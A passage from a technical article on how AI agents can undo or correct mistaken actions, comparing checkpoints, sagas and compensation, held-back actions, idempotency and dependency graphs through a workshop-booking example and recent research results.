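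A third option is to replay steps 3, 5 and 8 from the log and ask the model again only for steps 4, 6 and 7. This keeps the formula and the file name from changing by chance, but it requires knowing which steps depend on which, as copying steps from a branch does.

The approaches also differ in how many model calls they need. The table shows the number each needs to finish the local files, book a room for 21 May and send a new email. The counts are based on the assumption that the model chooses one step per call, the user enters the date by hand, and software can copy or repeat recorded local steps without a model. Cancelling the old booking adds one call in every case.

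| Approach | Model calls | Must someone know which steps used the date? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restore a checkpoint and have the agent redo the rest | 6 | No |
| Make a branch and copy steps 3, 5 and 8 to it | 3 | Yes |
| Reverse step 2 alone, then correct steps 4, 6 and 7 | 3 | Yes |
| Replay the recorded local calls, then correct steps 4, 6 and 7 | 3 | Yes |
| Ask the model again for every later step | 6 | No |
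| Ask the model again for steps 4, 6 and 7 only | 3 | Yes |

For an agent, asking the model again for every later step is practically the same as restoring a checkpoint and redoing the work, so it costs the same. The script model saves good work only when the software can reuse some recorded steps. Three extra calls hardly matter in an eight-step task. But if the agent had taken 40 steps and only three of them used the date, a full rerun would need 38 calls instead of three, and any of the 35 extra calls could change something that was already right.

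## Correcting effects that cannot be reversed

None of the undo models described so far can cancel the room booking for 14 May or change what 12 people have already read. Someone has to take new actions, such as cancelling the booking and writing to the recipients. Some researchers treat new actions as the general way to correct agents' mistakes, and returning to an earlier state as just one possible repair.

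Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, call the problem harm recovery. Undo restores the state before the mistake, whereas harm recovery can end in any safe state, meaning one where the agent has removed the harm or reduced it as far as it can. In their example, an agent installs a software update that turns out to be malicious. It could cut the computer off from the network, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and reinstall everything. All three may end in a safe state, but they differ in speed and in how much else they destroy.

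Correcting an effect with a new action doesn't depend on saved copies, and it can address effects outside the system, such as those at a venue or in an inbox. But the model that made the mistake often has to choose the correction too, and every correction is another action that can go wrong.

### Sagas

The best-known way to plan repairs in advance is the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem designed so that long database transactions would not hold on to data for hours and delay shorter ones. Each short transaction Tᵢ in a saga has its own compensating transaction Cᵢ, as DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas*, a page from a programming course, explains. If all goes well, the database runs

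T₁ T₂ … Tₙ

If something fails after Tⱼ, it runs

T₁ T₂ … Tⱼ Cⱼ … C₂ C₁

The compensations run newest first because a later transaction may depend on an earlier one. If an agent has booked a flight and then paid for a particular seat, it should get the seat refunded before cancelling the flight.

A saga avoids the delays by letting other transactions run between its steps. Other people can therefore see and use the result of T₁ before the saga has finished, and somebody may have built on that result by the time C₁ runs.

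### Why compensation is not undo

Running an operation A and then its inverse restores the exact starting state S. Running A and then a compensation C gives S ∘ A ∘ C, which differs from S but is a state the people involved can accept. If a shop charges a customer £100 by mistake and then refunds it, the balance is right again but the statement has two entries. If the charge left the account overdrawn for a day, the customer may also have paid a bank fee, which the refund doesn't cover.

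A correction email likewise leaves the original in the inbox. A recipient who read the original may already have bought a train ticket for 14 May. The sender can't compensate for that ticket without knowing about it, so a quick correction is more useful than a thorough one that arrives late.

### Compensation when nobody knows the steps in advance

A programmer can write a compensation for each step of a saga because the steps are known beforehand, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches compensations to tools instead of tasks. The booking tool's definition lists the cancellation tool as its partner, so any agent that books a flight can also cancel it. If a tool's developer hasn't named a partner, RAC uses a language model to find one. RAC also has to find the compensation's inputs, such as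 the confirmation number from the airline's reply to the booking, which it needs to cancel the flight.

RAC records every tool call in a log. When a call fails, it does the following:

1. It tries the same call again if the fault looks temporary.
2. It asks a model for an alternative tool.
3. If neither works, it compensates every logged call, newest first.
4. It adds a report of what it did to the agent's context, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

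Ordinary code carries out the rollback, so the agent doesn't have to keep track of what it has already done. Perera and colleagues compared this approach, RAC, with SagaLLM, which has a model plan the whole task and its compensations in advance and replan when something unexpected happens. On five planning tasks, RAC used 9,000–33,000 tokens per task and SagaLLM used 52,000–250,000. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run, so these results are for the repaired version.

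Planning can also produce too many repairs. In one task with a permanently broken machine, SagaLLM ran without a token limit and made ten new plans and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it abandoned the task. In a simulation this only wastes computing time, but it would be unacceptable in a real venue.

The test most like the workshop was a group booking, in which the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left no stray bookings in two of three runs, SagaLLM achieved this in one, and an ordinary agent never did. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, every method failed all three runs, which Perera and colleagues attribute to hallucination. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but they show that a stronger model alone doesn't make cleanup reliable.

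RAC would not suit the workshop user, because it rolls back everything. If the user could trigger a rollback after step 8, RAC would cancel the room and delete the agenda, but it would also remove the dietary column and the budget changes, if the tools have compensating actions for those. It might not correct the email. When RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having had no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because many harmless commands, such as printing, have no opposite, and an error each time an agent printed something would be a nuisance. Sending an email has no opposite either, so unless someone has named a tool for sending corrections, the rollback would undo the independent steps and leave the wrong date uncorrected.

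### Replacing a destructive step with a reversible one

A system can sometimes avoid the need for compensation. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. Their tools reject irreversible commands or replace them with reversible ones. For instance, if an agent asks to delete a file, the tool moves the file to a backup volume instead.

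The repair agent works in transactions of at most 20 commands. Before each transaction the software measures how badly the service is doing:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here A is the set of active alerts, V the set of broken service guarantees, L the set of machines out of service, and the weights w₁ to w₃ are positive. If the severity μ is no higher after the transaction than before, the changes stay. Otherwise a separate undo agent reverses them, newest first. Severity may rise during a transaction, as when an agent takes a machine out of service to move its work elsewhere. But if undo is exact and only one agent makes changes at a time, severity between transactions never exceeds its starting level.

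With GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed nine of 13 faults in one benchmark, and the best of three other agents fixed six. STRATUS fixed only two when it couldn't retry after a failed repair, and three when it could retry but didn't undo the failed repair first. Undo therefore accounted for most of the gain, because failed repairs tended to leave the service harder to fix. STRATUS took longer, averaging 812 seconds per fault compared with 223. A second benchmark is weaker evidence. STRATUS fixed half of its 18 faults, but in eight problems it took advantage of the fact that restarting the affected part removed the artificial fault.

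This approach has two limits for the workshop user. A wrong date sets off no alert, so μ would be the same before and after step 2 and the mistake would stay. Chen and colleagues also say exact undo remains difficult when an action involves outside systems, which may need compensation instead. They report exploring a form of selective undo, in which a model chooses a subset of the changes to undo, but give no results for it.

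### Holding an effect back until somebody confirms it

An email can't be moved to a backup volume, but email programs with a delayed-send feature hold a message for a short time after the user presses send so that the user can still cancel it. Cancelling doesn't reverse anything, because the message hasn't been sent yet.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to everything an agent does in a task. Changes to files go into a separate copy of the workspace, which the agent can read and build on. Emails, web requests and other outside actions go into an outbox. Cordon also records which results each action used. At the end of the task, it checks all the changes and actions together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the organisation's policy. It then either applies the file changes and releases the outbox, or discards both. An action that needs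 approval stays in the outbox until a person decides.

Checking the whole set of actions catches problems that no single action reveals. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and uses the summary to draft a message to colleagues. Each action looks normal, but together they may leak the key.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks built to contain such risks. An ordinary agent carried out the forbidden action in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. When a person approved every risky action, the average task took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.6. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, Cordon made no clear difference to the success rate.

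In a separate test, Cordon discarded failed changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences behind, mostly because it ignores files that Git doesn't track.

These tests covered leaked secrets, unauthorised changes and mass deletions. None involved a wrong fact in an otherwise legitimate email, so it is unclear whether Cordon would detect that 14 May contradicts the user's request. A person asked to release the email might notice the contradiction.

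Holding back an action is also harder when later steps need a reply to it. The email in step 7 includes the name of the room, which the agent learned from the venue in step 4. If the booking is still in an outbox, the agent doesn't know which room to put in the email. The agent could ask for a provisional reservation, if the venue offers them, or stop and ask the user to confirm the date before booking. The email is easier to hold because no later step needs a reply to it. If the agent had held the email until the user reviewed the work, the user could have corrected step 7 by editing the draft.

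CoAgent holds back emails and payments too, but only to stop agents from interfering with each other, so the user gets no time to find a mistake.

### When the agent can't tell whether an action worked

Every compensation is itself an action, and can fail in a way that leaves its outcome unknown. Suppose the agent asks the venue for a room on 21 May and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The venue may or may not have booked the room, and if the agent asks again, the user may end up with two.

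Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured how agents cope with this. Their main study used 12 tasks in areas such as payments, messaging and databases. They ran each task in pairs, once normally and once with a fault in which the service made the change but its confirmation never arrived. This let them separate an agent that can't do the task from one that can't recover. If Cᵢ is 1 when the normal run of pair *i* succeeds and Fᵢ is 1 when the faulty run does, the recovery rate is

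Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

which counts only the pairs whose normal run succeeded.

Across 2,880 pairs, the agents completed 83.54% of normal runs but recovered in 46.72% of the pairs they could otherwise complete. When an agent simply repeated the call after an error, 53.33% of trials produced a duplicate, such as a second charge for the same subscription.

Sah and colleagues tested two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, then ran the same tasks with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The commercial models completed 80.69% and 77.71% of the normal runs. With simple retries, they recovered in only about 21% and 22% of the pairs they could complete, and produced duplicates in 65.62% and 51.25% of trials. Better general ability evidently didn't help, because the agent lacked information that it couldn't get by reasoning.

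Supporting idempotency keys in every test service helped far more. An idempotency key is a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request, so the service can recognise the repeat and ignore it. When only some of the services supported these keys, the commercial models recovered in 33.20% of the pairs they could complete. After Sah and colleagues added support to the remaining services, the figure rose to 97.24% and the duplicates disappeared.

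An agent that can't rely on keys can check whether a change went through before retrying it. On four of the tasks, this raised recovery from 43.13% to 75.00%. It helped less when the fault occurred partway through a change with several parts. Simple retries never recovered from these faults, and checking first did so in only 25.89% of the pairs, all from one task.

UndoBench tests how agents handle technical faults they are told about at once, not undo that a user requests. The workshop mistake, by contrast, produced no error. Sah and colleagues also left out checkpoints, because an agent can't take a snapshot of a remote payment service, and sagas, because the agent had no compensating actions to call. The services were simulated, which is typical of the field. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, evidence for rolling back agents' actions comes mainly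 from code repositories and test systems.

The results still apply to the workshop, since the user needs a cancellation, a new booking and a second email. If any confirmation is missing, the agent should check the venue's bookings or its own sent folder before repeating an action.

### Restoring a checkpoint after a payment

An agent can also duplicate an action because it has gone back to a checkpoint from before it. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, give the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school:

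1. The agent reserves the budget and saves a checkpoint.
2. The school approves one purchase.
3. The agent chooses supplier R and authorises the payment.
4. The agent restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L, and merges that branch into its current work.

Restoring the checkpoint changed the agent's files and plans, but the payment to R remains authorised. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask the school to approve the same purchase again, or buy from L as well.

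Zheng and colleagues therefore have the surrounding software keep a record that the agent can't alter and that a restore doesn't rewind. Let *r* stand for reserving the budget, *a* for the approval, *p*_L and *p*_R for paying each supplier, and *s* for shipment. The school's policy allows two complete sequences:

r a p_L s  or  r a p_R s

After step 3 the record is r a p_R, and the policy allows only shipment next. A payment to L would give r a p_R p_L, which neither sequence contains, so the software blocks it.

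The record also has to show which real action each call refers to. After the restore, the approval call appears twice, once in the original work and once in the restored copy, but both refer to the same approval. Linking the two calls lets the software reuse the approval the school has already given. The software can't rely on the wording alone, because a repeated request may be identical to a request to buy a second laptop.

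Before the agent forks, restores or merges, a checker works out every way the task could still finish within the policy. It discards any that could leave a required result impossible to reach. If some remain, the change may go ahead and the software allows only those. If none remain, the checker returns a proof that there is no safe way to finish. Two plans can each be safe and still fail this test together. For example, suppose a normal software release needs approval before deployment, and an emergency release needs deployment first and a report afterwards. If the software has to keep both options open, it can't allow deploying first, because the normal release could then finish only in the wrong order. It also can't forbid deploying first, because that would rule out the emergency release.

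Zheng and colleagues proved the central parts in Lean and ran the checker on examples with 2 to 128 possible results, but they did not measure how often real agents make such mistakes. The checker only prevents further harm and won't get the money back from R. If the school now prefers L, somebody has to cancel the first order, and the policy has to allow that.

In the workshop, a record of this kind would survive a restore to the state before step 2. When the agent restarted, the software would still have the booking for 14 May and the 12 emails on file, and could require the agent to deal with them before booking or sending anything else.

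### Which repairs people prefer

To find out how people prefer an agent's mistakes to be repaired, Li and colleagues had a model write descriptions of harm done by agents and propose repair plans. They collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of plans from 230 people with programming skills, who also rated each plan on eight qualities.

People tended to choose plans that were fast and focused on the main problem. When two plans were rated the same on everything else, people were less likely to choose the more comprehensive one. How well a plan kept people informed made no clear difference overall, but it mattered more in some settings, such as managing access to systems. When two people judged the same pair of plans, they agreed only a little more often than they would by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). An agent therefore can't assume that its user wants the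 most popular kind of repair.

Li and colleagues also built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent starts on a computer where it has already done damage. In one task, the agent has posted a file of sensitive employee data to a public Slack channel instead of a private one. A good repair deletes the message, checks who still has access, posts the file in the right channel and explains the error.

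The researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own with a version that drafted ten plans, from which a small model trained on the human comparisons chose one. From the verdicts of people who watched videos of the repairs, they estimate that viewers would prefer the second version 67% of the time. The test measured preference, not how much of the harm remained. The planning instructions also ruled out sending email, so the results provide little evidence about the repair the workshop needs most.

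One participant noted that both agents in a pair had told people to disregard an earlier message, but neither had told them what to do instead. If an agent sent only "please ignore the date in my last email", people would not travel on 14 May, but they would not know when to attend the workshop.

### Rebooking the room and writing to the 12 recipients

Suppose all eight steps are still in place when the user notices the date. The agent can correct everything with five new actions, without using undo.

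| Order | New action | What it corrects | What stays behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Type 21 May in cell B1 | Step 2 | Nothing |
| 2 | Book a room for 21 May | Part of step 4 | Two bookings, for the moment |
| 3 | Change the agenda heading to 21 May | Step 6 | Nothing |
| 4 | Email the 12 people the right date and room | Step 7 | Two emails in each inbox |
| 5 | Cancel the room for 14 May | The rest of step 4 | A cancelled booking, perhaps with a fee |

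All three independent steps remain in place and no dependent step still has the wrong date, which is the best possible result. But the two counts don't include the last column, so a cancellation fee or a recipient's wasted train ticket would not change the score.

The agent books the new room before cancelling the old one because the user still wants a workshop. This order differs from that of a saga, which cleans up after a failed task by working backwards until nothing is left. If the agent cancelled the old room first and then found that the venue was full on 21 May, the user would have no room on either day and might want to reconsider the date. Booking first avoids that, though the user holds two rooms for a while. If the venue can move a booking from one date to another, a single request is better still, since the user is never left with two rooms or none.

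If the venue takes a day to confirm, the agent should email the 12 people without waiting, to say that the workshop is on 21 May and that the room will follow. Otherwise, they will spend that day making plans for 14 May. A third email to confirm the room is a small nuisance compared with a wasted journey. The subject line should mention the change of date, because people who have already put 14 May in their calendars may not open what looks like a copy of the same invitation.

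The five actions are easy to list because the example has only eight steps and a table of their dependencies. If the agent had also ordered lunch for 14 May during a 40-step run, and nobody remembered the order, the caterer would still arrive a week early.

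## Finding which later steps depend on the bad one

Copying good steps from a branch, rerunning only the affected steps and correcting mistakes with new actions all require a list of the steps that used the wrong date. The workshop example comes with such a list, but a real log doesn't, so somebody has to work it out. Any error in the list leaves a mistake in place or throws away good work.

### The dependency graph

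A dependency graph is a diagram of which steps used the results of which others. Each step is a point, and an arrow runs from step *i* to step *j* if step *j* directly used something that step *i* produced or changed. If *b* is the bad step, its dependent steps are

D(b) = all steps *j* that can be reached from *b* by following arrows

All the other later steps are independent and can stay. Following the arrows matters because a mistake can affect a later step indirectly. The workshop email would belong to D(2) even if it had not mentioned the date, because it depends on the room booking.

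Once the graph exists, a program can find D(b) almost instantly because it has to look at each arrow only once. Drawing the right arrows is harder. If an arrow is missing, a dependent step looks independent and the wrong information stays. The user loses good work or has to check it again when a false arrow makes an independent step look dependent. Either error also affects every step further along the same path.

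### Undoing a step together with everything that depends on it

Cass and Fernandes, in *Modeling Dependencies for Cascading Selective Undo*, proposed using such links to extend an undo. Suppose a programmer creates a class "Car" and then a method "fillTank" in it. Undoing the first action would leave the method without a class, so Berlage's selective undo would not allow this. Cascading undo removes the method too, and keeps undoing dependent actions until what remains makes sense. The user sees what is happening and can override it.

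Cass and Fernandes take the dependencies between steps from a task model, written in advance, that describes the parts of a job and the order in which people may do them. Their models are in Little-JIL, a language for describing work processes. A task can be sequential, with subtasks that must be done in order, or parallel, with subtasks that can be done in any order. If the user undoes the first subtask of a sequential task, the software also undoes the ones after it.

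A task model for the workshop might put the date, room, agenda and email in one sequence and the budget in a parallel branch. Undoing step 2 would remove the booking, the agenda and the email but keep the budget. But an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody has written such a model. If the software treated the whole job as one sequence, the cascade would remove everything after step 2, as restoring a checkpoint would.

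The order of steps is also only a rough guide to which later steps used the result of an earlier one. Cass and Fernandes began by assuming that task order covers all the important dependencies, but they acknowledged that data can create others. *Supporting Process Undo and Redo in Software Engineering Decision Making* (Zhao, Brun and Osterweil, 2013) proposed tracking provenance, a record of where each piece of work came from, so that a developer could redo an early task without losing much of the work done since.

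Some dependencies between steps leave no trace. In another of Cass and Fernandes's examples, a software designer renames class X to Y, then creates a method "addYListener" and an interface "YListener". Undoing the rename should change both later names, but the connection may exist only in the designer's mind. Cass and Fernandes left this problem for later.

Even a correct link doesn't settle what should happen to the later step. Suppose a user types "hello", puts it in italics, copies it and pastes the copy elsewhere. If the user then undoes the italics, the script model removes them from both copies, while Berlage's method removes them only from the original. The user could want either result. People in a study by Cass, Fernandes and Polidore (2006) preferred undo that took dependencies into account, but the workshop user would probably rather have the agenda corrected than deleted. The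 graph is therefore more useful to an agent for finding steps to repair than for finding steps to remove.

### Four kinds of dependence

A later step can depend on an earlier one in four ways, and a record of reads and writes shows only three of them.

| Kind of dependence | Example from the workshop | Visible in reads and writes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the same object | A later step reformats "14 May" in B1 as "14/05" | Yes |
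| Reading a changed value | The booking tool reads the date from B1 | Yes |
| Needing an object to exist | Step 3 adds a column to the sheet that step 1 created | Yes, if the log records creations |
| Relying on the context | The agent types "14 May" in the agenda because it remembers entering that date | No |

A later step that writes to the same object depends on the earlier step only if it used the old value. The reformatting step used it, but a user who types 21 May over the cell does not. You can tell the two cases apart if the log records whether the later step read the cell before changing it.

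When a step reads a value, the arrow should start at the most recent step that wrote that value. If the user had corrected B1 after step 5 and the agenda tool had then read the cell, the agenda would depend on the correction, not on step 2.

Reliance on the context is harder to trace because the model reads all of it before every step. Counting everything the model read as used would mark every later step as dependent, while ignoring the context would miss steps that used a detail the agent remembered, such as a date. The methods proposed for agents differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

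### Treating every later step as dependent

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, make the cautious assumption that each step depends on all the steps before it. Their system, from May 2026, looks for the step that caused a run to fail and repairs it:

1. For each step in the failed run, a model suggests up to three small corrections.
2. The system puts a correction in place and reruns every later step.
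3. If the run now succeeds with at least one correction, the step gets a causal responsibility score of 1. Otherwise it gets 0.
4. Among the corrections that work, the system keeps the one that changes the least text.

The log contains narrower links, such as which tool results a piece of reasoning refers to. One passage of the paper describes recomputing only the affected steps, but the formal description specifies rerunning everything after the corrected step.

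The tests covered about 3,000 problems from four benchmarks. The comparison methods were a single attempt without repair and two methods in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. The table shows the share of failed runs that each repair method turned into successes.

| Benchmark | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% |
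| MBPP, short Python programs | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% |
| SealQA Hard, questions that need web searches | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| MedBrowseComp, medical questions that need browsing | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures in all. The results for the two browsing benchmarks are weaker evidence because a model predicted whether each corrected run would succeed, and the runs were not executed. The repair prompts also included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate on SealQA Hard fell by 21 percentage points, to nearly zero.

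Requiring an agent to record its own dependencies can apparently make its work worse. On GSM8K, Bonagiri and colleagues had an agent write its work as labelled steps with links between them. Its accuracy before any repair was 75.0%, compared with 88.1% for an agent that wrote freely, and repairs only brought it back to 88.1%. Newer models may lose less accuracy.

In the workshop, CausalFlow's assumption catches every dependent step but also wrongly marks steps 3, 5 and 8 as dependent. That is acceptable for finding the cause of a failure, but for undo it gives the same result as rerunning everything, because no later step counts as safe to keep.

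### Tools that declare what they read and write

Tools can supply much of the graph. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office called EffectWorld in which every tool declares its footprint, as CoAgent's tools do. The footprint is a pattern that the call's arguments fill in. For example, a tool that updates a calendar event reads and writes the event with the given number, and a tool that searches the calendar reads all events. If the number isn't known when the software analyses the call, the pattern matches every event, which can create false links but won't hide real ones.

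EffectWorld uses two more sources of links, and both can connect steps that share a value only through the context.

A call's argument can be a reference to an earlier result. The model can write a short code that means "the number of the first event found by call 1" instead of copying the number itself. The program fills in the value when it runs the call, and the log then contains an explicit link between the two calls. If the agent had booked the room with a reference to the date in B1, the log would show where the date came from. But these references work only between calls in the same model reply, and the untrained Qwen3-4B model never used them, so a log would contain them only if the model had been trained to write them.

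The software can also find dependencies by matching values. A separate program, which removes unnecessary calls from a log, compares each argument with earlier results to find where the argument came from. If several results contain the same value, the program gives priority to one that also contains something the user mentioned.

An undo tool could use the same method to link the booking to step 2, since both contain "14 May". It would have to search earlier arguments as well as results, because the agent made up the wrong date itself and the spreadsheet may have returned only a success message. Matching could also trace the room name in the email to the venue's reply, and from there to the date. A plain search for "14 May" would miss that connection. Matching would still miss the date if the agent had reworded it, for example as "the second Friday of the month". A short value such as "14"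 could also match a row number in the budget formula and create a false link.

Kovalenko and Redchych used EffectWorld mainly to train small models. This training raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 53% to 99% on 498 tasks like those in the training data, from 52% to 81% on 775 harder ones, and from 74% to 83% on 547 tasks from an online shop whose tools the model had never seen. These figures measure how well the agent used its tools, not how many links were right.

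The program that removes calls gives more relevant evidence. On every set of tasks, it cut deliberately wasteful logs to exactly the number of calls in the best plan, and it accepted a change only if a replay reached the same final state. This suggests the links were good enough for this purpose in a simulated office with 18 well-described tools. However, selective undo has to drop calls that change something, and the program does that only when it merges several calls into one.

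### Actions that commute can still depend on each other

Two actions commute if doing them in either order gives the same result. Adding 5 to a stock count and adding 3 commute, but setting the count to 5 and adding 3 do not. Prakash and Knister's Conflict function is based on a similar test. Checking whether two actions commute is different from checking whether one used the other's result.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, keep the two questions apart. They describe an agent's work as an effect history, which separates what happened in the outside world from what the agent's software knows about it. Two of the relations in it are

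- dep(e₂ ← e₁), which means that whoever produced effect e₂ had observed effect e₁
- commute(e₁, e₂), which means that the two effects commute on the resource they share.

In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent works on two branches. The first reserves a room, and the second sends invitations that name it. The agent then keeps the second branch and abandons the first, which cancels the reservation, so the invitations now name a room that nobody has booked. Trofimov and Novikov call this contaminated speculation, and it would be just as harmful even if somebody could withdraw the invitations later.

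The workshop example requires checking both whether steps commute and whether one depends on the other. Steps 2 and 3 commute and neither depends on the other, so the dietary column can stay. The email depends on the booking, so it needs attention whenever the booking changes, even if the two calls could have run in the opposite order.

Other people's actions can also depend on the bad step. A recipient bought a train ticket for 14 May because of the email, but the agent's log doesn't include that purchase. Trofimov and Novikov point out that software can only prevent such dependencies, not undo them, by controlling when outsiders see the effects of a step.

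Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test undo, but it surveys current tool descriptions. In July 2026 they collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The standard has four optional labels, for tools that only read, may destroy something, are safe to call twice, or deal with the outside world. About 74% of the tools had at least one label, but the share falls to 53% when one publisher that supplied 45% of the sample is excluded. None of the labels can show what a call reads, which earlier call it depends on, or which other calls it commutes with, so tool makers would have to provide that information another way.

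### Tracing the effects of a faulty memory

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, come closest to building the graph that selective undo needs. They study agents that keep notes, called memories, from one session to the next. If a note is wrong, the agent may base conclusions, tool calls and further notes on it. Their method, dependency-guided rollback repair, starts when somebody has already identified the faulty note. It then has five stages:

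1. It builds a graph of notes, conclusions, plans, tool calls and answers, using links that the agent's software recorded during the run.
2. It follows the links from the faulty note to find everything that may be affected. Coming later in the run does not count as a link.
3. It spares any conclusion, plan or answer that also has independent support.
4. It deletes the faulty note, marks the unsupported results as invalid, and works out which of them the final answer needs.
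5. It reruns only those steps, in their original order, and produces a new answer.

The recorded links include citations, which are the identifiers of the notes and results that each conclusion relied on. Citations are one way to record what a conclusion depends on in the context, although a model may cite one source and be influenced by another.

Let F be the faulty notes and A₀ everything reachable from them. A step *v* has trusted support if it cites at least one item that is outside both F and A₀ and is not a user message. User messages don't count because they prompt a step but don't independently confirm it. For example, a conclusion stays if it cites both a faulty note and an unaffected search result that supports it.

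A step survives if it has one good source, even if that source supports only part of it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a plan that sets a destination and a budget, and survives because its source for the destination is sound. Similarly, if the plan to send the workshop email cited the wrong date and a separate list of addresses, the list alone would count as trusted support, and the software would leave the email uncorrected. Checking each fact in the email separately would be safer for undo.

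The main test had 150 cases of shopping, travel and customer support, and the researchers planted one to three faulty notes in each. Another 50 cases came from an existing benchmark, LongMemEval-V2, and most had several faults. Of the six comparison methods, one did nothing, three edited or cleared the agent's notes, one traced causes through the log without cleaning up the notes, and one had a model judge what to repair. All of them used GPT-4o, now an old model, and each ran only once.

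| Result | Rollback repair | Model as judge | Tracing the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct new answer, 150 cases | 85.3% | 77.3% | 60.7% |
| Correct new answer, 50 cases | 68.0% | 26.0% | 54.0% |
| Model calls per case, 150 cases | 5.7 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| F1 for affected conclusions, 150 cases | 0.566 | 0.946 | 0.853 |
| F1 for affected conclusions, 50 cases | 0.669 | 0.369 | 0.603 |

On the 150 cases, doing nothing never produced a correct answer, and the three methods that edited notes did so in at most 40.7%.

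The F1 scores are the nearest thing in these four papers to a measured accuracy for dependency links. They compare the conclusions that each method marked as invalid with the ones that really were affected. If TP is the number marked correctly, FP the number marked wrongly and FN the number missed, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A score of 0.566 means about 15 errors for every 10 conclusions marked correctly. The score doesn't show how many of the errors were missed links and how many were false ones, although the two have very different consequences for undo.

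The method still produced the most correct answers because the final answer depends on only some of the conclusions, but a user who wants to keep the later work needs the complete list of steps that depend on the bad one. The judge model was nearly perfect on the 150 constructed cases but poor on the other 50, so having a model read the log isn't reliably better than tracing links.

Without the support check, the method marked everything reachable as invalid, and F1 on the 150 cases fell from 0.566 to 0.507. Any drop in F1 means that fewer than 29% of the conclusions the check had spared were really affected, so it spared most of them correctly. But the share of correct answers rose from 85.3% to 88.0% without the check, so sparing some of them did harm.

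Some repairs also did not last. When Wang and colleagues repeated the final question using the repaired notes, 26.6% of the repaired cases failed again, compared with 12.1% for the model acting as judge. Rerunning nearly every step reduced the failure rate to 7.1% but needed 24 model calls per case.

### Two graphs of the same workshop

Suppose the booking tool reads the date from B1 at step 4, and the agent later takes the date and room for the agenda and the email from the booking record. If the log contains all those reads, the part of the graph that matters is

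```
2 ---> 4 ---> 6
        \
         ---> 7
```

All three dependent steps are reachable from step 2, and none of the independent ones are.

Now suppose the agent did the same work but took the date for the booking from its context. The files, the booking and the email are identical, but the log no longer contains a read of B1:

```
2      4 ---> 6
        \
         ---> 7
```

Because the link from step 2 to the booking was missed, the software finds no steps that depend on step 2. The links from the booking to the agenda and the email are still there, but the software never reaches them, so it misses all three dependent steps.

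The table shows what a cascade would do with these graphs and three others, assuming that the software deletes the agenda if it finds it, the venue accepts a cancellation, and a correction reaches the 12 people before they act on the date.

| Graph | Steps undone or compensated with step 2 | Independent steps that survive | Dependent steps still wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every link recorded | 4, 6 and 7 | 3 | 0 |
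| Step 4 took the date from context | None | 3 | 3 |
| Only the link to the agenda is missing | 4 and 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Every link recorded, plus a false link to step 5 | 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Every later step counted as dependent | 3 to 8 | 0 | 0 |

If only the agenda's link is missing, the agenda would still show 14 May, but the user might reasonably think the repair is complete because the room and the email are right.

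The false link could arise if the agent opened the whole attendee sheet to count people before correcting the budget formula, because the log would then show a read of B1. The cascade would restore the faulty formula. It would also undo step 8 if the software treated renaming the budget file as a change to something step 5 had written. Retro avoided errors like this by checking whether the data a program actually needed had changed.

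If software recorded each real link 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would find all three dependent steps in only 73% of runs like this one (0.9³). That share would be lower for 40-step runs with longer chains. The 90% is illustrative, since none of the four papers measures how often a log of ordinary office work misses a link.

A false link is easier to correct than a missed one, as long as the software shows the list before it changes anything. The user can see that the budget formula has nothing to do with the date and remove it from the list, but has no reason to check an agenda that the list leaves out. The software should therefore include links it has guessed, for example from matching values, and label them as guesses, but it should not undo a step based only on a guess. Checking whether an agenda heading contains the old date takes a few seconds, whereas restoring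 a faulty budget formula could cause a new mistake that nobody is looking for.

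## What the agent still remembers after an undo

To undo an operation, an editor only has to reverse it in the document, but an agent also has a record of its earlier steps in its context. After a selective undo of step 2, cell B1 is empty, but the context still contains the call that entered 14 May, the booking request, the venue's reply, the agenda heading and the email. If the user then asks the agent to order lunch for the workshop, it may order it for 14 May without looking at the sheet.

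### The agent's information and the state of the world

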